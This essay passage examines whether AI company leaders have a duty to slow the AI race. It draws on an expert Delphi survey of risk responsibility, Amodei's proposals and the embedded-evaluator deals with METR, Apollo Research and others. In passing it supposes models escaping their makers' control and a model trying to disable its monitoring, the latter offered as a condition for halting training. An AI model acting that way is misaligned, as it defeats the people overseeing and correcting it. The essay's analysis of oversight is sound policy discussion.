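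Kahn's argument is about acts that would be harmless if few people did them, such as exploring a wilderness on foot. She sets aside acts that are wrong by themselves, because we can expect people to stop doing them. If a company's system could cause a catastrophe by itself, its leader may already have a duty not to build it, which campaigning for a treaty would not fulfill.

Employees can organise too. Amodei's essay links the phrase "pacing the frontier" to an employees' letter of July 2026. An engineer who objects alone risks her job and may achieve nothing, but she risks less and is harder to ignore if many colleagues sign with her. After such a letter, the head of a company can't say that nobody warned him, and he has less reason to fear that his staff would leave if he slowed down, so that fear is a weaker excuse for not slowing down.

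### Responsibility for dealing with a risk

Experts on AI risk consider the companies that build AI to be among those most responsible for addressing its risks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

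The experts rated how responsible different groups were for addressing each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). Developers of general-purpose AI had a median rating of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Governments, regulators and standards bodies had similar ratings for most risks. Members of the public affected by AI mostly got 2 or 3, although the experts thought this group and AI users were the most vulnerable.

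These ratings measure responsibility rather than blame. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a combination of how far a group should take the lead in addressing a risk, whether it has the skills and resources to do so, and how much it contributes to the harm. A fire brigade would score highly on the first two for a fire it did nothing to start. Only the third has much to do with blame, and we can't tell how much it counted because the experts gave one rating for all three. The experts also rated kinds of organisation, not the people who run them, and weren't asked whether those people had an excuse.

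The study does count against the joint-action claim that the duty to end the race belongs to governments or to all the companies together, not to any single leader. The experts gave high ratings to both governments and developers, and one group's duty doesn't cancel the other's. Saeri and colleagues warn that when many share responsibility, it can end up belonging to nobody. Companies under competitive pressure may also push governments for weaker rules, so that both fail.

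The experts estimated that competition between AI developers or states had about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe over five years if nothing changed, and about a 7% chance if governments and organisations took practical, cost-effective precautions. A catastrophe here could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction. The exact figures deserve little weight, because the experts were not trained forecasters and may have imagined different precautions. But a leader who accepts even roughly similar figures has a strong reason to help bring about such precautions.

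### Five tests for a leader

If a leader has a duty to organise and hasn't given up racing, we can judge whether he takes the duty seriously by asking five questions:

- Does he tell the public what he knows about the danger, including things that embarrass his own company?
- Does he support laws that would bind him as well as his rivals?
- Has he said what he would do if the others did the same?
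- Has he taken precautions that cost little, even if nobody follows?
- Has he said what would make him stop, and who would judge whether it had happened?

None of these duties requires a leader to close his company while his rivals carry on, so he can't excuse neglecting them by saying that he couldn't stop the risk alone.

Amodei has been fairly candid. He wrote that Anthropic had also had incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, though less severe. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes his admission that in the company's long safety reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*, says that reports from Anthropic and OpenAI often contain material that is rather embarrassing for the companies. But he also says that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy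 a California law and kept another that it treats as the real one. If so, only requiring companies to publish reports may not reveal much.

Amodei's support for binding rules became more specific in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and outside evaluators, and would limit both the overall pace of progress and how much AI could automate its own improvement. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued for harm it carelessly causes. These rules would burden Anthropic too, which makes it harder to dismiss his support as an attempt to restrain his rivals. Still, the proposal was then only what he called an early outline.

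Amodei is less clear about what he would do if everyone else stopped. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. That is a reason not to stop alone, but it would not apply if those states stopped too. Mowshowitz, taking up a request from Alexander, wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone, and suspects he would not. Amodei's other reasons, that AI will bring great benefits and can be made safe, would count against even a universal pause. If those are his real reasons, he can't blame his refusal to pause on his rivals.

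Answering the question would help his rivals as well as his critics. In the first section's example of an assurance game, a company does better to hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 56% likely to hold back too. If a conditional promise from the rival raised that estimate from 50% to 60%, holding back would become the company's better choice.

Musk has offered much less. He wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new abilities from the public. That would prevent some misuse, but a system could still escape its makers' control before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally,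 long before releasing it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's most concrete promise was to let in outside evaluators, and Altman said the same day that OpenAI would do so too. A company could take this step alone without giving up much. It doesn't directly slow development, but it could help make a joint slowdown possible, because companies that agreed to one would need some way to check that the others were keeping their word.

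CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR staff had offices at Anthropic and access roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessors. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. OpenAI followed in November by signing agreements with four organisations, described in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Two of them announced their own terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

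| Company | Evaluator | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Reports on risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Reviews the part of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Needs approval to publish |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Looks for models that try to undermine human control | Six people for four months, with limited access; may explain those limits publicly |
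| OpenAI | Transluce | Reviews OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave | On site for six weeks |
| OpenAI | METR | Carries out two assessments of OpenAI's largest run of one kind of training | Access depends on what each assessment needs |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Analyses models while they are being trained | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will also publish |

By December 2026, Anthropic had kept most of its promise and OpenAI had begun a narrower version. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad that OpenAI did this with credible partners, but says it falls short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised. He thinks Anthropic's arrangements fall short too, because both companies have trade secrets to protect. CNA reports that both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, although Anthropic became more open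 during the talks. The companies also choose their own evaluators.

OpenAI can fairly answer that this is only a first phase. If it stops there, Altman will not have fully honoured his assurance to the public and his rivals, and they will have less reason to believe his next one.

Amodei sees steps like this as part of a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practice pushes others to copy it. He says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in it. Altman's quick promise supports this view and undermines the claim that nobody follows a company that acts first. But the step rivals copied required fairly little sacrifice, and OpenAI still delivered less than it had promised. Amodei also admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that being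 ahead speeds up the whole field.

The other two steps of his plan had not got far by December. The White House had encouraged companies to accept outside scrutiny and taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but neither measure limits how fast anyone may build AI.

### A condition for stopping

Amodei writes that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That is more than most leaders have said, but the promise depends on his own belief, and he doesn't say what evidence would change it. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why Amodei thinks he would notice in time that he was wrong. In February, Anthropic also weakened its pledge to pause, which is some reason to doubt that it would keep this vaguer one.

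A stronger commitment would name a result that would make the company stop. For example, Anthropic might promise to stop training a model if METR found that the model had tried to disable its monitoring and the company could not fix the problem within a month. But a precise condition can fail to cover a danger that nobody foresaw, and a company might avoid running the test that would trigger it. Anthropic could reduce the second problem by letting METR decide which tests to run, since METR already has people working inside the company.
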